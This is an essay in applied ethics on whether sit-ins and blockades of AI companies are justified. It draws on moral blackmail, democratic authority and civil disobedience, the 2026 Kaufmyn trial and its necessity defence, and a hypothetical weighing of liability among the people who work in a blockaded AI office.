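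Ten-Herng Lai's *Sit-ins, Blockades, and Lock-ons* offers another argument that does not depend on forfeiture. It discusses protesters who put their own bodies in the way, so that their targets must either stop or risk injuring them. This can look like what the philosopher Simon Keller calls moral blackmail, which means leaving someone a choice between doing what you want and doing something wrong. For example, if you refuse to look after my dog, I might abandon it on your doorstep because I know you won't let it die.

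Lai replies that a protest is not moral blackmail if its targets already have decisive reason to do what the protesters want. Activists in Australia locked themselves to a railway to stop a mining company's coal trains. Lai assumes that the company already had a duty to stop exporting coal, so the activists only gave it a further reason to stop. But he also assumes that abortion is permissible, so he thinks activists who chained themselves together inside a clinic committed moral blackmail by preventing people from doing something they were entitled to do. To be justified, protesters must also put only themselves at risk and have a sufficiently important goal, so Lai would not be justified in chaining himself to a colleague's door to demand an apology for a curt email.

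Lai does not discuss AI companies, but the argument applies to some blockades of them. If a company already has a duty to stop a dangerous experiment today, protesters who sit in front of the laboratory only give it another reason to stop. However, many critics think that companies should work more slowly or carefully rather than stop altogether. An engineer on her way to repair a safety fault has no duty to turn back, and neither does a cleaner. Protesters who make them choose between turning back and hurting someone would be blackmailing them.

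The argument also suits a sit-in better than a chain. A sit-in appeals to the conscience of people who are unwilling to step on the protesters, whereas a padlock also stops people with no conscience. Lai thinks that coercing coal companies may be justified too, either as defence or because it is fair for them to bear the costs of closing a harmful industry. Protesters who justify the chain as defence again have to show that it reduces the danger.

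Lai is more doubtful about protests that mainly send a message. A driver stuck behind climate activists' roadblock can't end the climate crisis by waiting in traffic. The activists are blackmailing her unless she already has a duty to listen to good-faith protest and act on it. She may have no such duty if the protesters have been careless about the facts, and Lai questions whether people who have already listened owe them any more attention.

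An engineer who signed *Pacing the Frontier* and then finds protesters blocking the door can fairly say she has already heard the warning. But unlike the driver, she may be able to refuse a dangerous task or press her managers to stop it, so she may be obliged to do more than sign a statement.

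## Deciding whether private protesters may impose the cost

An engineer may be obliged to do more about the danger from AI than sign a statement, but it doesn't follow that any stranger may force her to. John Locke drew a similar distinction in the *Second Treatise of Government* (1689). He thought you may kill a highwayman who demands your purse at sword point, even if it holds less than twelve pence, but not a man who refuses to return £100 that you left with him. The highwayman leaves you no time to appeal to the law, but you can take the other man to court. Protesters therefore need to explain why they can't leave the danger to public authorities.

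### The case for leaving it to public authorities

Locke thought that without a government everyone would be entitled to enforce the moral law, and that this would go badly because people judge their own cases too favourably. Thomas Christiano argues in *The Constitution of Equality* (2008) that when citizens disagree, a democratic decision gives each of them an equal say, so someone who overrides it treats her own judgement as worth more than other citizens'. They can object to that even if she is right.

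People disagree about AI in good faith, including some of those whom protesters lock out. Legislatures can also act. In 2024, California's legislature passed a bill on the safety of the largest AI models, which the governor vetoed. It passed a milder one in 2025, which he signed.

Wynd Kaufmyn, the Stop AI member whom a jury convicted over the February 2025 blockade of OpenAI, now seems to accept part of this argument. According to Gazetteer SF's *Stop AI protestor sentenced to jail, hopes to reconnect with Rafael Mandelman*, she said her group was turning to the legislators in City Hall because "they're the ones that need to stop those companies". Connor Leahy, whose group ControlAI briefs lawmakers, said in Democracy Now!'s *AI Superintelligence Is Not a Tool, It’s an Adversary Threatening Humanity* that most people he talks to in Congress have not heard about these dangers and are often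 very concerned. This suggests that meeting lawmakers might achieve more than a blockade. It also suggests that Congress has not yet considered the risk and decided to accept it, which makes it harder to accuse protesters of overriding a democratic decision.

The political scientist Markus Holdo thinks citizens may even have a responsibility to disrupt. In *Can AI tolerate a disruptive democracy?* (2026), he argues that democracies need protest, and cites Clarissa Hayward's view that disruption forces people to confront injustices they are motivated to ignore. This is a good reason to tolerate some disruption when the public is neglecting a danger. But it doesn't help us decide which disrupters are right, and anyone who believes the public is ignoring something terrible could make the same argument.

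### The same argument at an abortion clinic

In the summer of 1991, members of Operation Rescue blocked abortion clinics in Wichita, Kansas, for weeks, and police made about 2,600 arrests. The protesters believed they were saving children from being killed. Their argument has the same structure as Stop AI's. Both groups argue that people inside the building threaten innocent lives, that the law permits it, and that ordinary citizens may therefore block the entrance.

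A supporter of Stop AI could reply that AI is dangerous and that abortion is not murder. She may be right, but the clinic blockaders would say with equal confidence that abortion is murder. A rule that permits blockades only by people who are right doesn't help a public that disagrees about who is right.

Both groups were sincere and willing to go to jail, so neither trait distinguishes them. By their own beliefs, the clinic blockaders even had a better chance of success, because turning a patient away might prevent a particular abortion, whereas delaying OpenAI for a morning is very unlikely to prevent a catastrophe.

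Blocking the door of a clinic burdens the person outside more than blocking the door of an AI company does. A woman who can't enter a clinic may have to stay pregnant for longer than she wanted, or miss the legal deadline for an abortion, while an engineer who can't enter the office loses a morning. Judith Jarvis Thomson argued in *A Defense of Abortion* (1971) that even if a foetus has a right to life, it has no right to use someone else's body. Many opponents of abortion reject that argument, but they can hardly deny that an unwanted pregnancy is a much heavier burden than a delayed start to the working day. They would have to say that the life at stake justifies the burden, so they need to be surer of their case than the AI protesters do.

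AI protesters can also point out that Amodei himself thinks there is a serious chance that AI will destroy humanity, whereas doctors who perform abortions don't generally say there is a serious chance that they are committing murder. But Amodei still thinks that building AI carefully is justified, so he agrees with the protesters only in part.

Finally, the public has argued about abortion for decades and has often voted on it. In 2022, for example, Californians wrote a right to abortion into their state constitution. Nobody has held a comparable vote on whether AI companies may risk human extinction. This difference will shrink as legislatures pass more laws about AI, even if those laws disappoint the protesters.

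In a harder case, with no patient involved, suppose opponents of abortion spend one morning sitting in the doorway of an office that raises money for clinics. The fundraisers lose exactly what the engineer loses. Anyone who thinks police and courts should be lenient with AI blockades because they are short and peaceful should want the same leniency here. One group might still wrong the people it keeps out while the other doesn't, since that depends on whether the work inside is unjust. But a public rule has to work for people who can't agree about which work is unjust, so AI protesters who want a permissive rule must accept that their opponents, and people whose views they detest, may use it too.

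### Defence against officials

The philosopher Jason Brennan gives democratic authority much less weight. In *When All Else Fails* (2018), he argues that government officials have no special immunity from defensive action. If you may use force to stop a civilian from doing something, you may use the same force to stop an official from doing it in the same circumstances, even if a majority voted for it.

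Suppose a town votes to let a factory empty poison into a stream from which one family drinks. It is hard to believe that the vote forbids the family to block the factory's pipe. Christiano could agree, since he too thinks that democratic authority has limits and that a majority may not take away people's basic rights. If an election doesn't make an official who poisons a family immune from resistance, a legislature's failure to pass a law can hardly make an AI company immune. This last step extends Brennan's argument, which was about resistance to governments.

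Brennan's view removes one defence that companies might offer, but the ordinary rules of self-defence still apply. A woman who sees two men struggling in the street may step in. If half the bystanders tell her that the men are actors rehearsing a scene, she should find out more before she hits anyone, although she might reasonably stand between them in the meantime. AI protesters should likewise take disagreement seriously as evidence that they could be mistaken, and Brennan's argument supports obstruction much better than force.

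### People who have no vote

Most of the people an AI catastrophe would kill can't vote in the United States, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters. Christiano's argument relies on everyone having an equal say, so it gives a farmer in Peru no obvious reason to defer to a decision she had no say in.

But this argument gives the protesters little support, because the farmer didn't choose them to represent her either. People outside America also disagree about AI, and some may want the medicines it could bring. Clinic blockaders could point out that a foetus has no vote, so the argument doesn't distinguish blockading an AI company from blockading a clinic. It is a better argument for an international agreement than for letting a few people in San Francisco act on the world's behalf.

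### Breaking the law openly

Perhaps protesters can break the law without claiming the authority to make it. In *Expert Report*, written for the trials of two Canadian climate activists, Brownlee (2023) describes civil disobedience as a conscientious and communicative breach of the law that aims to change law or policy by deliberation rather than coercion. She rejects the view that civil disobedience must by definition show fidelity to the legal system, since Gandhi practised it with revolutionary aims. But she considers such fidelity a credible condition for defending civil disobedience in a working democracy.

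Someone who openly sits in a doorway and then answers for it in court leaves the final decision to the public. She is asking her neighbours to reconsider, without treating her judgement as worth more than theirs. Brownlee adds that a little lawbreaking may make public debate fairer, because the people who are heard most usually have the most money and the greatest interest in preserving the status quo. This argument applies well to AI companies, which are rich and benefit from the status quo.

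Both sides of a moral dispute can use this method. Henry Morgentaler, a Canadian doctor, openly performed illegal abortions in the 1970s and 1980s and called it civil disobedience. Three Montreal juries accepted that the procedure was medically necessary, and a 1988 Supreme Court decision led to the decriminalisation of abortion. A society can let people like Morgentaler and the clinic blockaders argue their case in court without letting either side decide the matter alone.

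Accepting arrest has limits as a justification. It doesn't compensate the engineer for her lost morning, and it justifies a brief blockade far better than an effective one. If Stop AI had kept OpenAI closed for a month, its members would have imposed their own policy on everyone, even if they served their sentences willingly. Protesters like to describe a blockade as both a defence against dangerous work and an appeal to the public, but the more it physically prevents that work, the stronger the first claim becomes and the weaker the second.

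A short, open sit-in seems compatible with respect for one's fellow citizens, at least while legislatures have barely considered the danger from AI. A campaign to keep a company shut until it gives in would need a threat so clear and so close that the harm would happen before the law could prevent it.

### The prosecution of Wynd Kaufmyn

Kaufmyn, a retired teacher from Berkeley, taught at City College of San Francisco for about 40 years and was 69 when she went to jail. The San Francisco District Attorney charged her with four misdemeanours over the February 2025 blockade: interfering with a business, trespassing with intent to interfere with a business, unlawful assembly, and refusing to disperse at a riot.

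Kaufmyn and her two co-defendants admitted that they had stopped business at OpenAI. According to KQED, they went to court to raise awareness rather than to prove their innocence. But Kaufmyn also hoped to use the necessity defence, which excuses an illegal act if the defendant committed it to prevent a more serious harm. Stop AI had announced the same plan for an earlier trial over its blockades in 2024, arguing that they were justified because OpenAI "is building something that could kill everyone".

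Kaufmyn's lawyers wanted evidence from Sam Altman to support her necessity defence. In November 2025, a member of her legal team served him with a subpoena while he was on stage at a San Francisco theatre. Altman's lawyers asked the court to quash it. On 21 November a judge left that decision to whichever judge would preside over the trial, and in December the court quashed it. Gazetteer SF reports that when Kaufmyn appeared for trial on 1 June 2026, her lawyers still hoped to reissue the subpoena and had not yet argued for the necessity defence. She expected the trial to last about ten days if the judge allowed that defence, and less if he did not.

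The San Francisco District Attorney announced on 9 June that the jury had convicted her on all four counts. Her lawyer later said that Judge Michael Begert had dismissed the business interference charge on First Amendment grounds, but Democracy Now! still listed that charge in August, so reports conflict about which convictions stand.

On 22 June, Stop AI announced her sentence of 14 days in jail, of which she would serve seven because each day in custody counts as two. She also had to pay fines and fees, or do 128 hours of community service instead, and stay at least 20 yards from OpenAI's headquarters. Her lawyer planned to challenge the order to stay away. Kaufmyn was due to begin her sentence on 14 August. She was apparently the first person anywhere to go to jail for protesting against the development of AI, according to the Israeli news site ynet's *"הראשונה בעולם": בת 69 מחתה נגד בינה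 מלאכותית* (2026). (Her co-defendant Guido Reichstadter had spent time in jail in December 2025, but for allegedly returning to OpenAI against a judge's order, and he was still awaiting trial.)

Reporting on the trial does not establish whether the jury was allowed to consider necessity, but two details suggest it was. Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, testified for Kaufmyn as an expert witness, and she told reporters that his testimony made the verdict surprising. ynet also reported that the jury was not convinced that her fear justified breaking the law.

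Neither sign is conclusive. A judge can let an expert testify for another purpose, such as showing that a defendant's beliefs were sincere, and still refuse to tell the jury that necessity could excuse her. ynet may only have been describing the conviction. The District Attorney's announcement praises the jury for focusing on the facts and "the governing law", but doesn't mention necessity. So the jury may have rejected Kaufmyn's necessity defense, or the judge may never have let the jury consider it.

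### Necessity in law and in morality

California's standard jury instruction on necessity requires the defendant to show that each of six things is more likely true than not. The table compares these requirements with the moral tests for a blockade.

| What the defendant must prove | Nearest moral test | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| She acted in an emergency to prevent significant bodily harm or evil to herself or someone else | Whether there is an unjust threat | The moral test doesn't require an emergency, and the legal one doesn't require anybody to be responsible for the harm |
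| She had no adequate legal alternative | Necessity | The moral test also considers milder illegal acts, such as sitting in the doorway without a chain |
| Her acts did not create a greater danger than the one they avoided | Proportionality | The moral test sets a much stricter limit on harm to people who are not liable |
| She actually believed that her act was necessary | Whether the protester is to blame | Her sincerity doesn't make the staff liable |
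| A reasonable person would have believed it too | Whether the evidence supported the blockade | Staff may still have a complaint if the evidence was misleading |
| She did not substantially contribute to the emergency | Responsibility for the threat | The law asks about the protester, while liability depends on the staff |

Kaufmyn would probably have had the most difficulty showing that there was an emergency. KQED quotes her as believing in "a credible risk of human extinction within the next one to three years", but an emergency usually means something more immediate, like a fire. A philosopher would care less about the date, because acting early may be necessary if the only chance to stop a catastrophe comes years in advance. Protesters would still have to show that chaining a door on a Saturday was part of that chance.

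Legal alternatives raise a similar problem. Kaufmyn could have moved to the sidewalk, lobbied legislators or supported a lawsuit. None of these was certain to work, and Law360's *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon?* reports that lawyers are cautious about suing to prevent an AI disaster in advance. In *United States v. Schoon* (1991), a federal appeals court held that protesters who break a law they don't object to, in order to change some other policy, can never plead necessity, partly because they can always petition Congress. California's courts don't have to follow that ruling, and its reasoning is incomplete as a moral argument, because a lawful alternative can be less effective at averting the threat, as when nobody reads the petition. But a blockade might also fail, and a protester can't dismiss lobbying as hopeless while relying on a blockade that is no more likely to work.

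The law also treats clinic blockades differently from AI blockades. In *People v. Garziano* (1991), a California court refused to let people who had blocked an abortion clinic plead necessity, because they were interfering with someone else's constitutional right. Nobody has a constitutional right to train an AI model, so that ruling would not have prevented Kaufmyn from using the defence. This distinction avoids the question of whether a foetus is a person, but it depends on what the constitution protected at the time.

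A defendant's mistake about the law can matter even when a necessity defence fails. Duane Morris' *California Court of Appeal Rejects “Necessity Defense” in Animal Rights Trespass Case* describes an activist who had obtained opinions from a law professor and a former prosecutor that his plan was lawful. The court rejected his necessity defence, but held that he should have been allowed to argue that he honestly believed the defence applied. One of his charges was trespass with intent to interfere with a business, which Kaufmyn also faced. This argument might help a protester, but her mistake would not show whether anyone inside the building was liable.

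### What the verdict leaves open

None of the six elements of the necessity defense concerns what the people affected by the protest have done. An injured hiker who breaks into a cabin can plead necessity even though its owner is innocent. In moral terms, necessity is therefore closer to a lesser-evil justification than to an argument from liability. If the jury had acquitted Kaufmyn on that ground, OpenAI's engineers could still have claimed that she wronged them.

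Her conviction is just as inconclusive. The jury might have thought that AI is extremely dangerous but that she should have protested on the sidewalk. It might have found her evidence too weak to meet the burden of proof, or the judge might have told it to ignore the danger. In any of these cases, an OpenAI executive could still be morally liable to lose a morning of work. The same is true if nobody there lost one, which is possible because the offices were closed.

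Max Tegmark, an MIT professor whom Holdo quotes, found it farcical that a 69-year-old woman went to jail for non-violent protest while chief executives who say their products may cause extinction did not. His frustration is understandable, but nobody had asked the jury to judge the chief executives. If the jury did consider necessity, its verdict is some evidence of how ordinary citizens, the people Kaufmyn had hoped to persuade, react after hearing an eminent researcher.

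## Judging one blockade, from chief executive to receptionist

The jury in Kaufmyn's trial had to judge one protester, but deciding whether a blockade wrongs anyone requires judging the people it keeps out. They may have little in common except the building they are trying to enter. Outsiders can rarely find out what each of them does and believes, so a hypothetical case is useful.

At nine o'clock on a Tuesday, 25 people sit down in front of the main entrance to an office building and stay until noon. They use no chain, touch nobody and wait for the police to arrest them. An AI company with 300 staff rents most of the building and is training its most capable model yet. A firm of architects has the top floor. Six people use the entrance:

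- The chief executive has publicly put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10%. Last month she refused a request from her staff to delay the new model by two months, because she was afraid of falling behind a rival.
- A senior capabilities researcher runs a team that makes the training of large models more efficient. He puts the risk at 5% and has never thought hard about whether he has a good enough reason to continue.
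- A first-year engineer writes software that prepares the training data. She has read the company's critics and concluded, on reasonable evidence, that the work is safe. Her visa depends on her job.
- A safety researcher tests the model for dangerous abilities. He can recommend a delay but can't order one, and on balance his work makes the model less dangerous.
- A receptionist sits at the front desk. She works for a contractor, which pays her by the hour.
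- An architect works upstairs and has nothing to do with AI.

Some of the tests have the same answer for everyone. We assume that the model poses a serious and unjust threat, and that the protesters have good evidence of it. Their sit-in is short and open, and they will answer for it in court, so they are not trying to impose their policy on everyone else. They interrupt people at the office, where the dangerous work happens. Three hours is also far less than the most a liable person could have to bear. The remaining questions are how much each person contributes to the threat, how far each is to blame, and whether the blockade does any good.

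### Who controls the company

Very few people may control an AI company. Anthropic went public with an arrangement that gives its seven co-founders joint ownership of one special share, which carries 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters. A trust whose members have no financial stake in the company elects most of the directors. Employees who are not founders receive shares that let them vote on only a few matters.

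The founders' power comes from special voting rights, not from owning most of the company. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, reports that each founder has about 240 million ordinary shares. Anthropic put 846.8 million shares, about 5% of the company, into its own Public Benefit Fund, so each founder must own roughly 1.4%. They have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, but they could give away 98% and still have a say over the special share. The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO* notes that without such voting rights, the founders would have only a limited voice once the public owned shares. Because the founders have these rights, a member of the public who bought shares in November may profit from what Anthropic builds but has little say in what it builds.

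Others can limit a chief executive's power in such a company. If most of the founders can't agree, their special share generally votes the same way as the public's shares, and the trust could elect directors who want to replace her. But according to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026), the trust has no authority over strategy or daily management. The chief executive is therefore much more likely than the trustees to answer a request for a two-month delay.

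Staff have more power together than separately. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's filing as allowing the founders and employees to overrule the trust if they act together. In November 2023, more than 700 of OpenAI's about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned and reinstated Sam Altman as chief executive, and he was back within days. A first-year engineer can still fairly say that she is powerless on her own, since the letter would have worked just as well without her signature.

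### Pay and the cost of leaving

In the third quarter of 2026, the average Anthropic employee cost the company $106,920 a month in pay, shares and benefits, or nearly $1.3 million a year, according to Kabir (2026) in *Anthropic's employee bill hit $1.7 billion in one quarter*. Ingham (2026) reports in *Staff at OpenAI's UK arm cost £2.3m each on average in 2025* that OpenAI's British subsidiary spent about £2.3 million on each of its 110 staff that year.

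Pay varies widely around these averages. About two-thirds of the British staff's pay came as shares, and AI researchers earned the most, according to IT之家's *OpenAI伦敦分部去年人均薪酬超230万英镑，堪比英超球星* (2026), which summarises a Guardian report. The office also has sales, marketing and government affairs teams. So the capabilities researcher probably earns much more than the average and the first-year engineer much less. The averages don't cover the receptionist, because a contractor pays her.

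Someone who earns a lot can usually afford to leave. 80,000 Hours, an organisation that gives career advice, warned in 2023 that people who aren't financially or psychologically prepared to quit should probably not work at an AI lab, and it recommended having enough savings for at least 6 to 12 months. The capabilities researcher could save that much quickly, and several rival companies would like to hire him. The engineer might have to leave the country if she quit. Many technology companies give new employees no shares until they have stayed for a year, so she might leave with little more than her salary. The receptionist might find it hardest to go even a month without wages, but she has the least reason to leave.

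A person's wealth also affects how much we can fairly ask her to bear. Jubb gives the example of someone who wrongfully destroys a very expensive art collection. It may be wrong to make her pay for all of it if that would leave her unable to support herself. Conversely, a rich person may be able to bear a cost easily without being to blame for anything.

### Who can object

80,000 Hours told readers they probably wouldn't influence many specific decisions at an AI lab unless they were very senior. Other employees could still complain internally, blow the whistle or resign, and managers would take criticism more seriously from someone who was good at the job. By that standard, the capabilities researcher has a lot of influence he isn't using. If he told the chief executive that his team would stop work until she agreed to the delay, she would have to listen.

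The first-year engineer could add her name to an open letter, as 1,171 people did with *Pacing the Frontier*, though that may take more courage than it seems. In 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, which asked companies not to retaliate against staff who raise concerns about risk. All the signatories who still worked at OpenAI stayed anonymous. An engineer who says nothing may be afraid of losing her job, so her silence is weak evidence that she doesn't care.

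The safety researcher's job is to object, but nobody has to listen to him. IT之家 also mentions that one of OpenAI's safety leads resigned in October 2026, saying the company's culture was broken and AI companies were nowhere near careful enough. Resigning would be a powerful objection, but the researcher could make it only once, and he would no longer be there to test the next model.

### A verdict on each person

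The chief executive is liable whether liability requires responsibility or blame. She could have delayed the model, she believed it might help cause a catastrophe, and she went ahead because she didn't want a rival to overtake her. That reason might justify her decision if people were safer with her company in the lead, but she never tried to find out whether they were.

It could still be wrong to keep the chief executive out on a particular morning. Lim imagines an official who is responsible for a plan to send aid to the needy and adds unreasonable conditions that cause an injustice. Lim thinks the official's work could be a legitimate target and protesters could still have to leave it alone, because disrupting it would stop the aid from arriving. If the chief executive was on her way to approve an urgent security repair, everyone the repair would protect would have a legitimate complaint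 about the blockade, even though she would not.

The capabilities researcher is also liable under both standards, though he is less to blame than she is because he didn't decide about the delay. He knowingly takes what he considers a 5% risk with other people's lives, and he has had plenty of warning about his line of work. 80,000 Hours told people not to take jobs that make the training of very large models more efficient unless they were extremely confident that the company was doing good.

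The standard matters most for the first-year engineer. If responsibility is enough, she is liable to bear a small burden, because she chose work she knew might endanger people. 80,000 Hours thinks people at the start of their careers probably have little impact. That is a reason to set a low limit on what she must bear, but a three-hour delay is probably still within it. If liability requires blame, she is not liable. The protesters might then justify delaying her as the lesser evil, but they would owe her an apology.

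The engineer's visa only partly excuses her. Lim notes that someone who contributes to an injustice under duress is less involved in it than someone who does so voluntarily. The engineer wasn't under duress when she took the job, though she has come closer to it since. She could fairly object to a protest that put her job at risk, but arriving late one morning is unlikely to do that.

The safety researcher is not liable under either standard, because his work makes the model less dangerous. If the company needed his approval to release the model and he gave it despite failed tests, he would be complicit and therefore liable.

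The receptionist hands out visitors' badges. The company needs someone at the front desk, but it also needs an electrician, and few people would blame the electrician for the model. Lim points out that if any contribution is enough for liability, even ordinary citizens may be liable for injustices they contribute to in everyday life. The receptionist would be liable too, which is a good reason to require more than a trivial contribution.

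The architect contributes nothing. The protesters don't intend to delay him, but they know they will, so they have to show that the good they do considerably outweighs what he loses.

The table gives the verdicts, assuming that the blockade makes the model less dangerous. If it doesn't, nobody is liable to it.

| Person | If responsibility is enough | If liability requires blame | What the blockade costs |
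|---|---|---|---|
| Chief executive | Liable | Liable | Nothing |
| Senior capabilities researcher | Liable | Liable, though less to blame | 20 minutes |
| First-year engineer | Liable to a small cost | Not liable | Three hours |
| Safety researcher | Not liable | Not liable | Three hours |
| Receptionist | Not liable | Not liable | Three hours and $75 in wages |
| Architect | Not liable | Not liable | 20 minutes and the start of a meeting |

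### The executive who loses nothing

The most liable people lose the least, largely because of ordinary working arrangements. The chief executive had already planned to spend Tuesday morning on video calls from home. The capabilities researcher sees the crowd and works from a café instead. The engineer can reach the training data only from computers inside the building. The safety researcher needs machines that the company keeps off the internet, because he is testing whether the model can break into computer systems. The receptionist can't do her job remotely, and the contractor that employs her doesn't pay her $25 an hour while she waits outside. After 20 minutes, a security guard lets the architect in through the loading bay.

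These details are invented, and the result might differ in another building. If the chief executive had been due to chair a meeting in person, she might have lost more than anyone. But senior staff can often choose where they work, while receptionists, guards and cleaners usually can't. Protesters also can't easily choose whom they block at a shared entrance. Pho reported that in November they blocked the doors to the lobby of Anthropic's building.

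The blockade would hardly hurt the chief executive financially either. Suppose the 300 staff lose 260 hours between them. At Anthropic's average cost of about $617 an hour, assuming a 40-hour week, that time is worth about $160,000. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's third-quarter revenue at $16.8 billion, so the company would take in that much in about 76 seconds.

The engineer might object that she has to stand outside while the person who refused the delay is at home. The protesters have an answer if keeping her out really slows the model down. Someone who blocks a getaway car can stop a bank robbery, and the driver can't complain that the man who planned it is safe at home. But if the engineer catches up on her work that evening, the blockade has held her up without slowing the model. The receptionist has a stronger complaint. She is more like a shopper whose car is stuck behind the getaway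 car, and the protesters should at least pay her the $75.

### Doing the sums

It is tempting to settle the matter by adding up the costs and benefits. All the numbers that follow are invented.

Of the company's 300 staff, 240 lose 20 minutes each (80 hours) and the other 60 lose three hours each (180 hours), for a total of 260 staff-hours.

Suppose a catastrophe would kill eight billion people, and the blockade reduces the chance of it by one in a trillion. The blockade saves 8,000,000,000 ÷ 1,000,000,000,000 = 0.008 lives on average. If each person would otherwise have lived another 40 years, that is 0.32 years, or about 2,800 hours of life. The protesters seem to have done much more good than harm. But if the blockade reduces the chance by only one in 100 trillion, it saves about 28 hours, fewer than the 260 hours lost. If it causes a backlash that makes a catastrophe more likely, it leads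 to a further loss of life on average, on top of the 260 hours.

| Effect on the chance of catastrophe | Hours of life saved | After subtracting 260 staff-hours |
|---|---|---|
| Falls by one in a trillion | About 2,800 | About +2,540 |
| Falls by one in 100 trillion | About 28 | About −232 |
| Rises by one in a trillion | About −2,800 | About −3,060 |

A sit-in's benefit equals its cost if it lowers the chance of a catastrophe by about one in 11 trillion. Nobody can measure a sit-in's effect that precisely, or even tell whether it raises or lowers that chance.

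A protester could argue that one in a trillion is far too low. Suppose a year's delay would reduce the chance of catastrophe by one percentage point, and the blockade delays dangerous AI by one second. The blockade then reduces the chance by about one in three billion and saves about 2.5 lives on average. This modest-sounding assumption makes the benefit more than 300 times as large as the one-in-a-trillion figure does.

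Her opponent can do the same thing in reverse. If a crying receptionist on the evening news reduced the chance of a law delaying dangerous AI by two months by just one in a million, the protesters would lose about five seconds of expected delay for the one they gained. Each side can reach the answer it wants by choosing an assumption that nobody can check.

Even if we knew the right number, the calculation would leave out most of what matters about liability. The total would still be 260 hours if the protesters had blocked a bakery by mistake, or if the capabilities researcher had lost three hours and the safety researcher only 20 minutes. The calculation also treats missing an hour of work as equal to losing an hour of life, although almost anyone would rather miss the work. And it puts no limit on what protesters may do. If one second of delay saved 2.5 lives, the same calculation would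 seem to justify things far worse than a sit-in, which is why people need rights that a favourable estimate can't remove.

The 260 hours also omit everyone who isn't on the company's payroll. If 20 contractors lose three hours each and 90 people upstairs lose 20 minutes each, the total rises by 90 hours to 350. More than a quarter of the lost time would fall on people who mostly have no part in the danger, and they would have a complaint even if the protesters were right about everything else.

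### Common errors

Employees of the same AI company can affect its danger in opposite ways, although people who argue about these protests often judge them by their employer alone. The capabilities researcher makes the model more dangerous, while the safety researcher makes it less so. Job titles can also mislead people. 80,000 Hours thinks that marketing and fundraising for an AI company are fairly likely to do harm, because they add to the hype and speed up development. A saleswoman who has never written any code might therefore contribute more to the harm than the first-year engineer.

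Pay also proves neither blame nor innocence. Someone who earns a million dollars a year has a motive to believe her work is harmless, but she may have examined the question honestly anyway, and the safety researcher may earn as much. If the chief executive worked for a dollar a year and gave all her shares to charity, she would still have refused the delay.

Contractors are easy to overlook because they don't appear in the company's pay figures or, usually, in the protesters' speeches. But some of them, unlike the receptionist, are more than bystanders. Suppose a freelance programmer on a six-month contract writes half the code for the capabilities researcher's team. He has no shares and no vote, but he contributes more to the danger than most of the company's employees do.
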